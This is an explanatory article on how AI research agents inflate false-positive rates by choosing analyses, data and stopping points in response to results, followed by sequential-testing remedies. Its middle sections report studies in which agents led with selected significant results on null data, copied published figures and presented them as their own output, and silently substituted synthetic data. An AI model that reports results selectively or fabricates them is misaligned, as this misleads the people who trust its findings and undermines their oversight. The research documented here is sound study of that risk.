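# Keeping conclusions valid when AI systems choose their own experiments and data

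## How choosing in response to the data makes a statistical test misleading

An AI research agent is an AI system that plans and runs experiments or analyses, reads the results and decides what to do next. Such agents train and tune other AI models, analyse medical and economic data, and write up their findings. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, cite an early 2026 survey in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used coding agents, which write and run their own programs.

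Researchers use statistical tests to judge whether a result could be due to chance. A test's stated error rate holds only if nobody chose the test, the data or the stopping point after seeing the results so far. Research agents make these choices, often many times a day. Statisticians have studied the problem since the 1940s, mostly for factories and clinical trials, where a person made each choice and each observation cost money.

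### Basic terms

Suppose an agent has to find out whether a new training recipe (the data and settings used to train a language model) makes a model pass more test items than the old recipe does. It trains one model with each recipe and tests each model on 1,000 items picked at random from a large pool. The old-recipe model passes 600 and the new-recipe model passes 650.

The null hypothesis is the claim under test that there is no effect or difference. Here, it is that both models would pass the same share of the whole pool. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Two equally good models would show a gap of 50 items or more, in either direction, in about 2% of such comparisons, so the p-value is about 0.02. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant, and reject the null hypothesis, when the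 p-value is 0.05 or less. A p-value of 0.02 does not mean that the recipe has a 2% chance of being useless. Patra and Jha (2026) warn against this misreading when they review statistical practice in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*.

The false-positive rate, or type I error rate, is how often a test rejects a true null hypothesis. When the null hypothesis is true and the test is exact, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it is 0.05 or less one time in twenty. Power is how often a test detects a real effect. If the new recipe truly added five percentage points, a comparison with 1,000 items per model would reach significance a little under two thirds of the time, and one with 2,000 would do so about 90% of the time.

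A confidence interval is a range of effect sizes that are reasonably compatible with the data. In the example the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.8 to 9.2 points. The 95% describes the method: if the agent repeated the whole study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gain. (The true gain here is the gap between these two particular models. Two training runs of the same recipe also differ by chance, so a claim about the recipes themselves would need several runs of each.)

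In an adaptive experiment, later steps depend on data already collected. Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments*, give the usual reasons for running one: participants can get better treatment during the experiment, the experimenter is more likely to identify the best option, and less data is wasted. The same reasons apply when the participants are training runs and the wasted resource is computing time.

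### Where an agent can react to its results

A research agent's working loop can be very short. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy's 2026 program, in which an agent proposes a change to the training code, trains briefly and keeps the change only if the score improves. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) sets out a more disciplined version, in which the agent runs one experiment at a time and compares the result with the current best, or champion. The agent keeps a winning change as the new baseline and reverts a losing one. *Athanor* (2026) extends the loop to a team of agents that read a shared record of requests, saved models, measurements and notes.

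These loops can run for weeks without human involvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports on A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran all the post-training (the stage after a model has learned from bulk text) of a 30-billion-parameter model. Over four rounds, it proposed changes to the data and training recipe, launched the runs, read the evaluations and decided what to keep. Its entry scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the top human entry scored 0.87.

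At four points in such a loop, the results so far can steer the agent.

- When to stop. The agent tests 200 items per model, looks at the p-value, tests another 200 if the result is not yet significant, and ends at the first p-value below 0.05.
- What to measure next. If the new recipe leads on mathematics items and trails on reading items, the agent may draw more mathematics items. Or it may drop a variant of the recipe after a poor start, so that the variant never gets a chance to recover.
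- Which hypothesis and analysis to use. "Does the recipe raise the pass rate?" can turn into "Does it raise the pass rate on hard items?" once the hard items look promising. Gunsilius and colleagues give a parallel from economics: an agent studying a minimum-wage increase focuses on teenagers because the estimated effect on them came out larger than the effect on adults.
- Which data and results to keep. The agent may write off a low-scoring run as unstable and repeat it, exclude answers that its grading script could not read, or report one variant out of a dozen.

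The ordinary test assumes that all four were settled before any data came in, because a p-value compares the observed result with the results the same procedure would have produced on other data if there were no effect. If other data would have led the agent to stop later or to study adults instead of teenagers, the procedure includes those alternatives as well as the test in the write-up, and its error rate can be very different from that of the single test.

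### How large the distortion is

Take selection among results. The agent tries twenty variants of the recipe, none of which does anything, and compares each with the old recipe on fresh items for both models. Each test has a 0.95 probability of coming out non-significant. All twenty do so with probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36, which leaves a probability of

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

that at least one is significant. Half the time the smallest of the twenty p-values is below 0.034. An agent that reports only its best variant will therefore usually have a "significant" improvement to report, out of twenty recipes that changed nothing. The calculation assumes independent tests. If the agent measures the old recipe once and reuses that score in all twenty comparisons, the tests rise and fall together and the figure drops to roughly 40%, which is still eight times the stated rate.

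Choosing the best result also inflates the estimated gain. A pass rate measured on 1,000 items is typically off by about 1.5 points by chance, and the highest of twenty such rates exceeds the true rate by nearly three points on average. If a loop stores the winner's score as the next baseline, the baseline includes that error, and a later change that really helps may score below it. The same problem occurs in medicine. Patra and Jha cite an analysis of 23,551 randomised trials which estimated that, among trials reporting p-values between 0.001 and 0.05, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect only about 90% of the time.

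Repeated looks at one growing data set do less harm per test. Suppose again that the recipe does nothing, and that the agent tests at the 5% level after each fifth of the items, stopping at the first significant result. Five independent tests would give a false positive 23% of the time. But each look includes all the data from the looks before it, so the tests largely agree with one another, as Albers (2019), in *The problem with unadjusted multiple and sequential statistical testing*, explains. The true figure is about 14%. Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe worked on this inflation in a 1969 paper, part of a line of research that Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article*, trace. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, tabulates the rates for equally spaced looks:

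| Looks, each at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

An agent that tests after every batch of items and can always add another will eventually get a significant result, even if the two models perform equally well, so its false positive rate approaches 100%. Stopping at that point also exaggerates the difference between the models, because the agent stops when chance has made it look unusually large.

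Testing many variants and checking each one repeatedly raises the chance of a false positive more than either does alone. If the agent tries twenty useless variants and checks each one five times, each variant has about a 14% chance of producing a false positive. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.86^20, or about 95%.

### Planned adaptation, selection and fabrication

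An experimenter can react to the data and still run a valid test by using a planned adaptive design, which means writing down before the start when to look, what threshold to apply at each look and what to do in each case. A statistician can then calculate how often the complete rule gives a wrong result and set the thresholds strictly enough to hold the overall false-positive rate at the chosen level. The course chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols* works through a trial with three planned looks and 90% power. With one standard set of thresholds, the trial needs on average 72% of the sample that a design with a single final test would need if the effect is real, and 14% more than that design if there is no effect. With another standard set, it needs 80% if the effect is real and 1% more if there is none. An agent paying for computing time would usually choose one of these designs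 over a single final test.

Selection occurs whenever what the agent tests, keeps or reports depends on how the data turned out, whether or not anyone intended it. People do this in good faith. Researchers who like an idea add participants after a disappointing result and test again, and *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* notes that they often regard this as a legitimate way to gain statistical power. Albers cites surveys in which 36.9% of ecologists and 55.9% of American psychologists admitted that they had, at least once, collected data until the result was significant.

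Even mild selection can make a test misleading, as an example from Gunsilius and colleagues shows. An agent has two possible analyses, and it reports analysis A with probability 1 − p, where p is A's p-value. The agent is therefore more likely to report A when p is small, but it doesn't search for significant results. If there is no effect, the agent reports A 50% of the time, and it reports A with a p-value of 0.05 or less 4.875% of the time. The false-positive rate among reported results is therefore 4.875/50, or 9.75%, nearly double the stated 5%. Running a test twice on fresh data and keeping the lower p-value, which most researchers would recognise as cheating, gives the same rate. Real agents can select much more strongly. When the same economists asked four frontier agents for a compelling finding in simulated data with no effects, the agents reported significant results between 54%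 and 98% of the time.

Fabrication means reporting data or results that no experiment produced, or describing an analysis other than the one the agent ran. Statistical corrections cannot fix it, because they all assume the reported numbers are real. Gunsilius and colleagues make this explicit in an assumption they call "Trust your agent", which is that the agent's code computes the p-value it is supposed to and the agent describes its analysis truthfully. If this assumption fails, someone has to check the raw outputs or rerun the experiment.

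Selection can be hard to tell from fabrication from outside. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems that carry a research project from idea to finished paper. Both occasionally used only part of the data provided, or generated synthetic data, and did not disclose this in the paper. Using part of the data is a form of selection, and a statistician who knew how the system chose that part might be able to correct for it. Replacing the real test set with synthetic data without telling the reader amounts to fabrication, even if the system did so only because a file failed to load.

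### Why AI agents raise the stakes

Human researchers have always had these temptations, but their searches were slow. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) compares behavioural experiments on people with ones in which AI models replace the human subjects. Recruitment, payment and ethics review limit how many versions of a study anyone can try on people, whereas another version with AI models takes seconds and costs pennies. Ordinary machine-learning benchmarks are also cheap to run, but their fixed test sets and standard metrics leave researchers less to choose. An agent that designs its own evaluation can try versions just as cheaply, without those limits on its choices.

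An experiment also has a very large number of defensible versions, because the choices multiply. A dozen prompts, three model families, several settings and a few ways of scoring make hundreds of combinations. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

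Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents data from the same American health survey. They told one to find a link between vitamin D and depression and the other to find none, both using only defensible methods. The first reported a link with a p-value of 0.0006, and the second reported no link with a p-value of 0.855. Because the agents were told which result to find, the experiment doesn't show what an agent would do without such instructions. It does show that requiring defensible methods hardly constrains the answer.

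Fa and Culjak also explain why habits from programming mislead here. When a coding agent keeps revising a program, tests reject the wrong versions, so more attempts tend to bring it closer to a working program. An agent that keeps revising its analysis of one fixed data set has no such tests, and each attempt adds another explanation that the data seem to support. They point out that, since each attempt takes little effort, the agent could equally use its attempts to try to refute the finding.

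A p-value of 0.03 is moderate evidence if it comes from the only test an agent ran, but if it is the lowest of twenty, it is about what chance would produce. Readers can't tell which happened, because discarded attempts leave no trace in the finished paper. An agent's work is easier to record than a person's, and the agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* has to log each experiment before submitting it. Such logs help reviewers. When Luo and colleagues had a language model look for methodological flaws in AI-generated research, it was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, no better than chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. But a log of training runs shows only the number of runs. The agent may have scored each run in ten different ways before choosing one, and a reader can count those attempts only if the log also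 includes the analysis commands.

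## What AI agents do when they can choose which result to report

An agent free to choose its analysis might settle on a standard method and report whatever comes out, or it might choose the analysis by its result. Researchers can find out which it does by giving it data in which the true effect is zero. Every significant result is then a false positive, and an agent that ignored the results when choosing would report a false positive in about 5% of data sets.

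### A job programme with no effect

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated a randomised trial of an employment-support programme. Each data set had 2,000 participants at four sites, and a random half of the participants at each site entered the programme. The data covered nine outcomes, including employment, monthly earnings and psychological distress, measured after six and twelve months. The equations that generated the outcomes did not include the programme, so its true effect on every outcome was zero.

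The agents received the data, a description of the variables and a prescribed method. In its simplest form, the method compares the average outcome of the two groups within each site. The agents could choose the outcome, the follow-up date, which participants to include and which background characteristics to adjust for. In the prompt, the economists wrote that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study". They also invited the agents to explore the data, and asked them to explain their choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

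Four models each analysed about 100 data sets: OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6.1-Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6.1-Sol then read the opening of each report of a significant result, including its own, with the statistics masked, and judged whether the opening warned the reader.

| Agent | Reports that led with p ≤ 0.05 | Share of those with no concrete reason for doubt in the opening | Share of those whose opening conceded that the finding fails |
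|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 | 85% | 1% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 | 70% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 | 31% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 | 35% | 54% |

The individual tests were sound. The economists took programs that Luna had written for a companion version of the trial and ran them on new data sets that contained no effect. The programs gave significant results 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, close to the 5% expected from a test at the 5% level. The excess in the table therefore comes from the agents' choice of which test to report.

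Nine outcomes at two dates make 18 comparisons. If these were independent, 60% of data sets would contain at least one significant result by chance. Subgroups and adjustments add many more comparisons. In its significant reports, Luna counted a median of 90 tests, and the other three models counted between 312 and 378. With that many tests, nearly every data set has a significant result. Luna almost always led with one, while Opus led with a non-significant result in 45 of its 97 reports.

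The warnings matter when comparing the models, because a reader who sees "this is consistent with chance" in the first lines is unlikely to be misled by the p-value below it. If we count only the significant reports that opened without a concrete reason for doubt, the rates fall to about 83% for Luna, 62% for Sol, 23% for Sonnet and 19% for Opus. Even the lowest is nearly four times the stated 5%. A program that collects p-values from many reports would miss the warnings, so the higher rates would apply.

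The request invited selection, because a team that asks for its most compelling lead wants the agent to explore, which is a normal part of research. The experiment also had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether agents select more than people would. It does show that a p-value of 0.05 means little after such a request, even though nobody asked for a significant result or told the agents to hide their search.

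When the programme had a real effect, the agent usually found it. In further simulations, the economists let the programme raise employment after twelve months by 6.2 percentage points, which also changed hours, earnings and training. In 12 of 99 data sets, Luna led with an outcome that the programme had not affected. When the effect was 9.6 points, it did so in 1 of 99. The agent picks out strong effects just as it picks out lucky noise, so selection does most harm where real effects are absent or weak.

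### Placebo versions of published studies

Because agents might behave differently with simulated data than with real data, Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the test with data from three published economics studies: a trial of a workplace wellness programme, a trial of financial information for mothers, and a survey experiment on ethical shopping. For the two trials, they shuffled the record of who had received the treatment, which breaks any link between treatment and outcome but leaves the rest of the data unchanged. They added an imaginary treatment, assigned at random, to the data from the shopping survey.

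They made 34 placebo data sets from each study and gave them to Luna with nearly the same prompt. It reported a significant effect in all 34 wellness data sets, 33 of the 34 on mothers and 32 of the 34 on shopping, or 97% overall. Luna is unlikely to have repeated findings it remembered from training. The economists had renamed the variables, changed the years and removed names, and they found no mention of the studies' authors or titles in the logs of all 24,542 sessions, including later reruns. They ran only Luna on these data, so the 97% can't be extended to the other three models.

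### How an agent arrives at a favourable analysis

In a second kind of test, the economists gave the agent a narrower question, which left it less room for choice. They used data that David Card and Alan Krueger collected for a well-known 1994 paper on the minimum wage. The data cover 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage, and neighbouring Pennsylvania, which did not. The agent had to compare the change in employment in the two states and report the "most statistically compelling finding" among the analyses it could justify.

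The agent could still choose whether to count all employees or convert part-timers into full-time equivalents, whether to include managers, and whether to adjust for restaurant chain. Together, these choices make up a specification, the exact version of an analysis that someone runs. On the full data, Luna's chosen specification gave a gain of 2.97 employees per restaurant (p = 0.025), while Card and Krueger had reported a gain of 2.30 (p = 0.055).

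To see what drove the choice, the economists ran Luna again on about 3,000 random subsets of 150 restaurants and recalculated each analysis with the options Luna had not chosen. Luna chose each employment measure between 2 and 12.6 times as often when that measure gave the lowest p-value as when it did not. It also adjusted by chain more often when doing so gave a lower p-value. Luna's default measure was full-time equivalents without managers, which it picked 39% of the time even when another measure gave a lower p-value. The reported p-values bunched just below 0.05.

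A stronger model reviewed the analyses without seeing their results and judged 98.5% of them methodologically sound. A reviewer who checks whether a method is acceptable can't detect that the agent would have chosen a different acceptable method if the data had been different.

On the same task, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with the most statistically compelling result in 97% of its runs. On the full data, it wrote that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". It had still run those analyses, but they didn't affect what it reported. Sonnet returned to its original specification in about 90% of the subsets, whether the result was favourable or not. GPT-6.1-Sol returned to its own in 18% of the favourable subsets and 9% of the others.

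Sonnet might have been drawing on a paper it knew, since it named Card and Krueger in 19% of its runs. The economists tested this by disguising the data. Sonnet then named Card and Krueger in 11% of runs and chose its original specification less often, about 77% of the time. That rate was again the same for favourable and unfavourable subsets. Recognition may have made Sonnet's choice more uniform, but it doesn't seem to explain why the choice didn't depend on the result.

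Yet the same model reported a false positive as its main finding in 74 of 100 data sets from the job programme. A likely reason is that the minimum-wage question has an obvious main analysis that a cautious agent can use. A request for one compelling finding among nine outcomes has no such default, so the agent has to choose on some other basis.

### Refusals, rewording and invented results

In a February 2026 working paper, *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, Samuel Asher and colleagues at Stanford tested how the wording of a prompt affects p-hacking, which is searching through analyses until one is significant. They ran 640 sessions, using eight different prompts, in which two coding agents analysed data from four papers that had found no significant effect. The agents produced consistent analyses when given plain requests and refused when asked outright for significant results. Their behaviour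 changed when the prompt presented a search through specifications as a proper way to explore the data.

A refusal that depends on wording protects mainly against people who ask bluntly, which researchers seldom do. They ask for robustness checks, alternative approaches or the clearest result, usually in good faith. The job-programme experiment included a request of this kind, for a "compelling, defensible finding", and the four models hardly ever refused it.

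Pressure to reach a particular result can also have effects other than selective reporting. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex the data and code behind 54 published papers and asked them to reproduce specific results. Ten of the 221 tasks lacked essential data or code, so the right answer was that the result could not be reproduced.

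With only the data and code, both agents recognised all ten. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code was right 63% of the time and Codex 90%. When the researchers also told them to try "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and choose results close to the published ones, Claude Code was right 70% of the time and Codex 60%. When the agents failed, they took numbers from the paper and presented them as their own output. With ten tasks and three runs of each, the difference between 63% and 70% means little, so access to the paper alone accounts for Claude Code's drop from 100%.

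Copying a number from a paper and presenting it as a reproduction is fabrication, and checking for missing files or rerunning the code would expose it. Neither would catch Luna's choice of employment measure, because Luna's code ran on real data and produced the reported number.

### Many AI analysts and one data set

Even when the correct answer is unknown, researchers can measure how much defensible analyses disagree. An earlier project gave 29 human teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

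In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) repeated the exercise with AI agents, using the referee data, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and American election surveys with a question about television news. For each data set they fixed the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, and left the rest of the analysis to the agents. Four models from 2025 (two Claude and two Qwen) produced 4,946 analyses. A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run and passed 3,303.

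The researchers also tested five versions of the instructions. In the first three, they told the agent that the hypothesis was probably false, gave no indication either way, or said that it was probably true. In the other two, they asked the agent to search for the specification that best supported the hypothesis, and in the stronger of these they added that it must do so by any means. Between the most sceptical version and the strongest request for support, the share of analyses supporting the hypothesis rose by 34 percentage points on the television question and by 66 on the programming question.

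Most of that shift came from the explicit instruction to search. Agents told that the hypothesis was plausible reached only modestly different conclusions from those told that it was implausible. This is mildly reassuring for ordinary users, who often reveal what they expect but rarely tell an agent to search.

Auditing narrowed the gap between versions but did not close it. The auditor rejected 21% to 23% of analyses under the three milder versions and more than half under the two that demanded support. It could identify no fault in many of the analyses that passed.

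These figures measure disagreement, not false-positive rates, because nobody knows the true answers. The disagreement becomes dangerous when someone can choose among the runs. Suppose 30% of careful analyses of a data set support a hypothesis. A researcher who runs five agents and keeps the most favourable report will get one that supports the hypothesis 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5), even if each agent chose its analysis without regard to the result. The selection then happens outside the agents, so nobody can detect it from any single agent's log.

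A detailed specification can reduce the spread of agents' estimates. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the referee study and let them depart from it where they saw reason to. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's, so the choices the team hadn't documented mattered little on this question.

### Persona effects that disappeared

Political loyalties might influence an agent the way an instruction does. Jiacheng Miao, Jonathan Pritchard and James Zou tested this in *The agentic garden of forking paths* (2026). They told agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to adopt a view for or against immigration and to analyse whether immigration lowers public support for welfare programmes. Among the analyses that passed a review of their methods, 12 of the 17 by anti-immigration agents found a significant negative effect, and 9 of the 17 by pro-immigration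 agents found a significant positive effect.

Gunsilius and colleagues repaired a faulty merge in the data file and reran the experiment with the same prompts. With Sonnet 4.6 they got almost the same result as before: 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found what their persona would want. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent did. The average difference between the two camps was −4.5 standard errors with Sonnet 4.6, 0.4 with Sonnet 5.5 and 0.2 with Luna. The last two differences are close to zero and opposite to the direction the personas would favor.

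The comparison of Sonnet 4.6 with Sonnet 5.5 is more informative than the Luna result because it covers an older and a newer version of the same model line. There is no earlier measurement for Luna, which may never have responded to personas of this kind.

Although a persona had not swayed Luna, Luna was still selective about which result it emphasized. The economists next posed as a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank who wanted to "lead with the most compelling finding" in a policy brief. Luna tested six measures of welfare support and got a negative estimate for each. It led with support for the unemployed because that estimate was the clearest, even though the finding was awkward for the supposed client. Luna led with the same analysis in 13 of 20 further runs with this prompt, and in 11 of 20 runs with a matching anti-immigration prompt. It chose the result for its strength, regardless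 of the politics in the prompt.

### Fixed habits and built-in selection

Some of an agent's choices follow habit and don't respond to the data. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, isolate these choices by comparing 158 analyses by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with those of 164 human research teams. The human teams had all used the same 720 million trades to test six hypotheses about how trading in European stock-index futures changed over time. GPT-5.2 received the same instructions and a description of the data, but it never saw the trades because they were confidential. It wrote code that the three researchers ran on their own computers, and it revised the code only if the program failed or left results missing, so it had little chance to pick an analysis by its result.

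The AI estimates differed significantly from the human ones on five of the six hypotheses, and the AI estimates usually varied less. For the yearly change in clients' share of trading volume, the middle 80% of estimates spanned 0.1 percentage points for the AI and 3.7 for the humans. For market efficiency, where the main choices alone allow 1,440 different analyses, the spans were 7.5 points for the AI and 27.3 for the humans. The AI estimates varied more on one hypothesis, about how often clients use market orders, with a span of 120 points compared with 2.5 for the humans.

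The model kept to a few conventions. It mostly measured change over time by fitting a straight line, while the human teams were split between fitting a line and averaging the changes. It rarely removed outliers or the opening and closing minutes of trading, though a fair number of human teams did. Three other OpenAI models made similar choices. Huang and colleagues call the differences from human practice "AI errors", but they take no position on which side was right.

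Habits like these don't raise the false-positive rate, because the model would make the same choice whatever the data showed. But if 158 runs of one model agree, it may be because they share a convention, and if that convention is unsuitable, they are all wrong. Agreement among runs of one model is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among independent teams. It also doesn't contradict the wide spread that Bertran and colleagues found, since they mixed four models and five sets of instructions and let the agents look at the data.

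Luo and colleagues tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, the two automated research systems described earlier, for both habit and selection. To rule out memorised answers, they invented a task in which a program must learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting rows of coloured shapes. They built 20 benchmarks (standard test sets) of increasing difficulty and gave them meaningless names in random order. They also gave each one a "best previous score", which was higher for the easier benchmarks. Each system had to pick four benchmarks for evaluating its own method.

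The systems tended to choose benchmarks with high previous scores or the first few on the list. They did not favour benchmarks on which their own method did well. Choosing benchmarks with high previous scores favours easy tests and can make a method look more capable than it is. Taking the first on the list is arbitrary but doesn't depend on the results. The order in which the task listed the performance measures also affected which ones the systems chose, but the researchers found no sign that the systems picked whichever measure made their results look best.

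The systems did select results at a later stage, when they decided which experiments to write up. Machine-learning researchers normally divide their data into a training set, a validation set for choosing among versions, and a test set for one final check. In both systems, the component that scored experiments had access to the test results. It favoured experiments that did well on the test set even when their training or validation results were weak. The reported score is therefore inflated, like the winning score among the twenty useless recipes.

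The cause is the software around the language model. A more careful model might not help, because the scoring component would still pass it the experiments with the luckiest test results. The developers could prevent this by hiding the test results from that component until the choice is final.

### What a changing error rate means in practice

An agent's false-positive rate depends on the model, the prompt and the data set. The results did not influence Sonnet 5.5's choice of a minimum-wage analysis, but it led with false positives in three quarters of the job-programme data sets. Luna did not change its answers to suit its political persona, but it reported an effect in 97 of 99 data sets that had none. A developer who tested only for persona effects would have passed both models.

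The measurements also go out of date quickly. Gunsilius and colleagues cite work by Owen Queen and James Zou, who found that most published findings about language models weaken or disappear within 15 months. The persona effect was gone in newer models within months of its publication. Bertran and colleagues tested models that their makers have since replaced, and newer models may be harder to steer or respond to different wording.

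Nobody can therefore use a published rate, such as 54% for Opus, to discount the next p-value that Opus reports. A team that relies on an agent can measure the rate for its own setup by copying the placebo design, which means shuffling the treatment labels, running the agent with the usual prompt, and counting how often it reports a significant result. This works if the treatment was originally assigned at random. A hundred runs are enough to distinguish a rate near 5% from one near 50%, but not from one of 8%. The team would have to repeat the runs after every change of model or prompt.

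Such a test gives an average over everything the agent might report. To assess one particular finding, the team can use a correction that Gunsilius and colleagues developed, which reruns the agent on subsets of the actual data. Alternatively, the team can limit the agent's choices in advance, with rules whose error rate a statistician can calculate without knowing how the model behaves. Such rules are most fully developed for deciding when to stop collecting data.

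## Deciding when to stop collecting data

Testing at the 5% level after each fifth of the data raises the false-positive rate to 14%. To bring it back to 5%, the experimenter can either plan the looks in advance and use a stricter threshold at each, or replace the p-value with a measure of evidence that stays valid however often it is checked. Planned looks detect real effects more often, but they don't suit an agent that decides for itself when to look and when to stop.

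### Thresholds for planned looks

Suppose the agent compares the two training recipes on 1,000 items per model and looks at the results after every 200. At each look it computes a z-score, the difference in pass rates divided by the typical size of the chance error in that difference. In an ordinary 5% test, a z-score above 1.96 or below -1.96 is significant.

Stuart Pocock proposed in 1977 using the same raised threshold at every look. Two years later, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed thresholds that start very high and fall almost to the usual level. The thresholds below come from SISCER's *Interim Monitoring*, lecture notes from a summer course in clinical statistics at the University of Washington. The table also shows how often the first false positive would occur at each look if the recipe did nothing.

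| Look | Pocock: z (p-value) | First false positive here | O'Brien–Fleming: z (p-value) | First false positive here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 (0.016) | 1.6% | 4.56 (0.000005) | below 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.41 (0.016) | 1.2% | 3.23 (0.0013) | 0.1% |
| 3 | 2.41 (0.016) | 0.9% | 2.63 (0.008) | 0.8% |
| 4 | 2.41 (0.016) | 0.7% | 2.28 (0.023) | 1.7% |
| 5 | 2.41 (0.016) | 0.6% | 2.04 (0.041) | 2.4% |
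| Total | | 5% | | 5% |

An experiment can cross a threshold for the first time only once, so the chances in each column add up to the overall false-positive rate. With Pocock's thresholds, these chances shrink with each look because many experiments that would cross at a late look have already crossed at an earlier one.

The O'Brien–Fleming thresholds are easier to understand as a lead in the number of items passed. If the models pass about 62.5% of items, the new-recipe model needs a lead of about 44 passes at every look. With Pocock's thresholds, the required lead grows from about 23 passes at the first look to about 52 at the last. The original example's result, 650 passes against 600, has a z-score of 2.31. At the fifth look, it would be significant under O'Brien–Fleming but not under Pocock.

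Losing a result like that at the end is the main drawback of equal thresholds, and SISCER notes that Pocock himself recommends against them. Strict early thresholds can also guard against stopping because of early mistakes. The staff in a new trial may not yet understand the protocol, and the grading script in an agent's experiment may have a bug that nobody has noticed.

A cruder rule, which goes back to John Haybittle and Richard Peto, needs no special calculation. The agent requires a p-value of at most 0.001 at each of the first four looks and at most 0.046 at the last. The chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of these five thresholds, which is 0.05, however the looks are spaced. But because the last threshold is so much looser, a result that wasn't significant at the fourth look can become significant at the fifth even if the evidence has weakened.

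### Spending the error rate

The Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming thresholds assume equally spaced looks at the data, and the experimenter has to fix the number of looks in advance. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets removed both restrictions by treating the error rate as a budget. Before the experiment starts, the experimenter chooses a spending function, α\*(t), which gives how much of the error rate the experiment may have used once a fraction t of the planned data has been collected. The function rises from 0 at the start to the full error rate at the end.

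One popular function imitates O'Brien and Fleming. For a one-sided test (one that looks for an improvement only) with a 2.5% error rate, it is

α\*(t) = 2 × [1 − Φ(2.24/√t)],

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. SISCER works through a survival trial that plans to continue until 200 patients have died.

1. The first look happens to come at the 58th death, so t = 58/200 = 0.29. The function allows 0.003%, and a z-score exceeds 4.00 that often by chance.
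2. The second look comes at the 110th death, so t = 0.55 and the allowance is 0.25%. A computer searches for the threshold at which the chance of having crossed at either look equals 0.25%, and finds 2.81.
3. At the 200th death the whole 2.5% is available. The same search gives 1.97, barely above the 1.96 of a trial with no early looks.

The thresholds depend only on the fraction t of the planned data collected by each look, so an agent that planned 1,000 items and looked after 290, 550 and 1,000 would use the same three thresholds. A function that approximates Pocock's method, α\*(t) = α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t), would already allow a 1.0% chance of a false positive by the first of these looks.

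The agent can choose when to look as it goes, but it can't base that choice on the results. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* states this condition. If the z-score just misses the threshold after 550 items and the agent therefore looks again after 560, the calculation no longer applies. Human committees usually satisfy the condition because they meet on set dates. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft international guideline that the US drug regulator published for comment, allows small shifts in timing to fit such meetings. An agent that sees a running score after every item has many more chances to break the condition. Its developers can prevent this by having a separate program carry out the looks on a fixed schedule.

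The method can greatly reduce the amount of data needed when an effect is large. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, describe a Brazilian trial of mechanical clot removal after a stroke. The trial's investigators planned to enrol 690 patients and to analyse the results after 25%, 50% and 75% had completed follow-up. The result crossed the threshold at the first analysis, with 174 patients, and the investigators stopped enrolment.

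### The price of looking early

A design with early looks needs a somewhat larger maximum sample to keep the same power. In an example from SISCER, a trial with a single final test needs 165 patients per group for 90% power. With four looks, it needs 168 under O'Brien–Fleming-style spending and 195 under Pocock-style spending. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* replays a completed blood-cancer trial under different designs. There, the O'Brien–Fleming-style design needs 702 patients and the Pocock-style design needs 838. At the second look, the Pocock-style design would have ended the trial as unlikely to succeed, while the O'Brien–Fleming-style design would have continued it.

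In clinical trials, stopping for futility means ending a trial because success has become unlikely. This reduces power but can't add false positives, because the trial ends without claiming an effect. FDA recommends non-binding futility rules, which the experimenter may override without raising the false-positive rate. A binding rule allows slightly easier thresholds for success because the experimenter commits to stopping when the rule is met. If an agent continues anyway, the false-positive rate is no longer guaranteed to stay within its limit.

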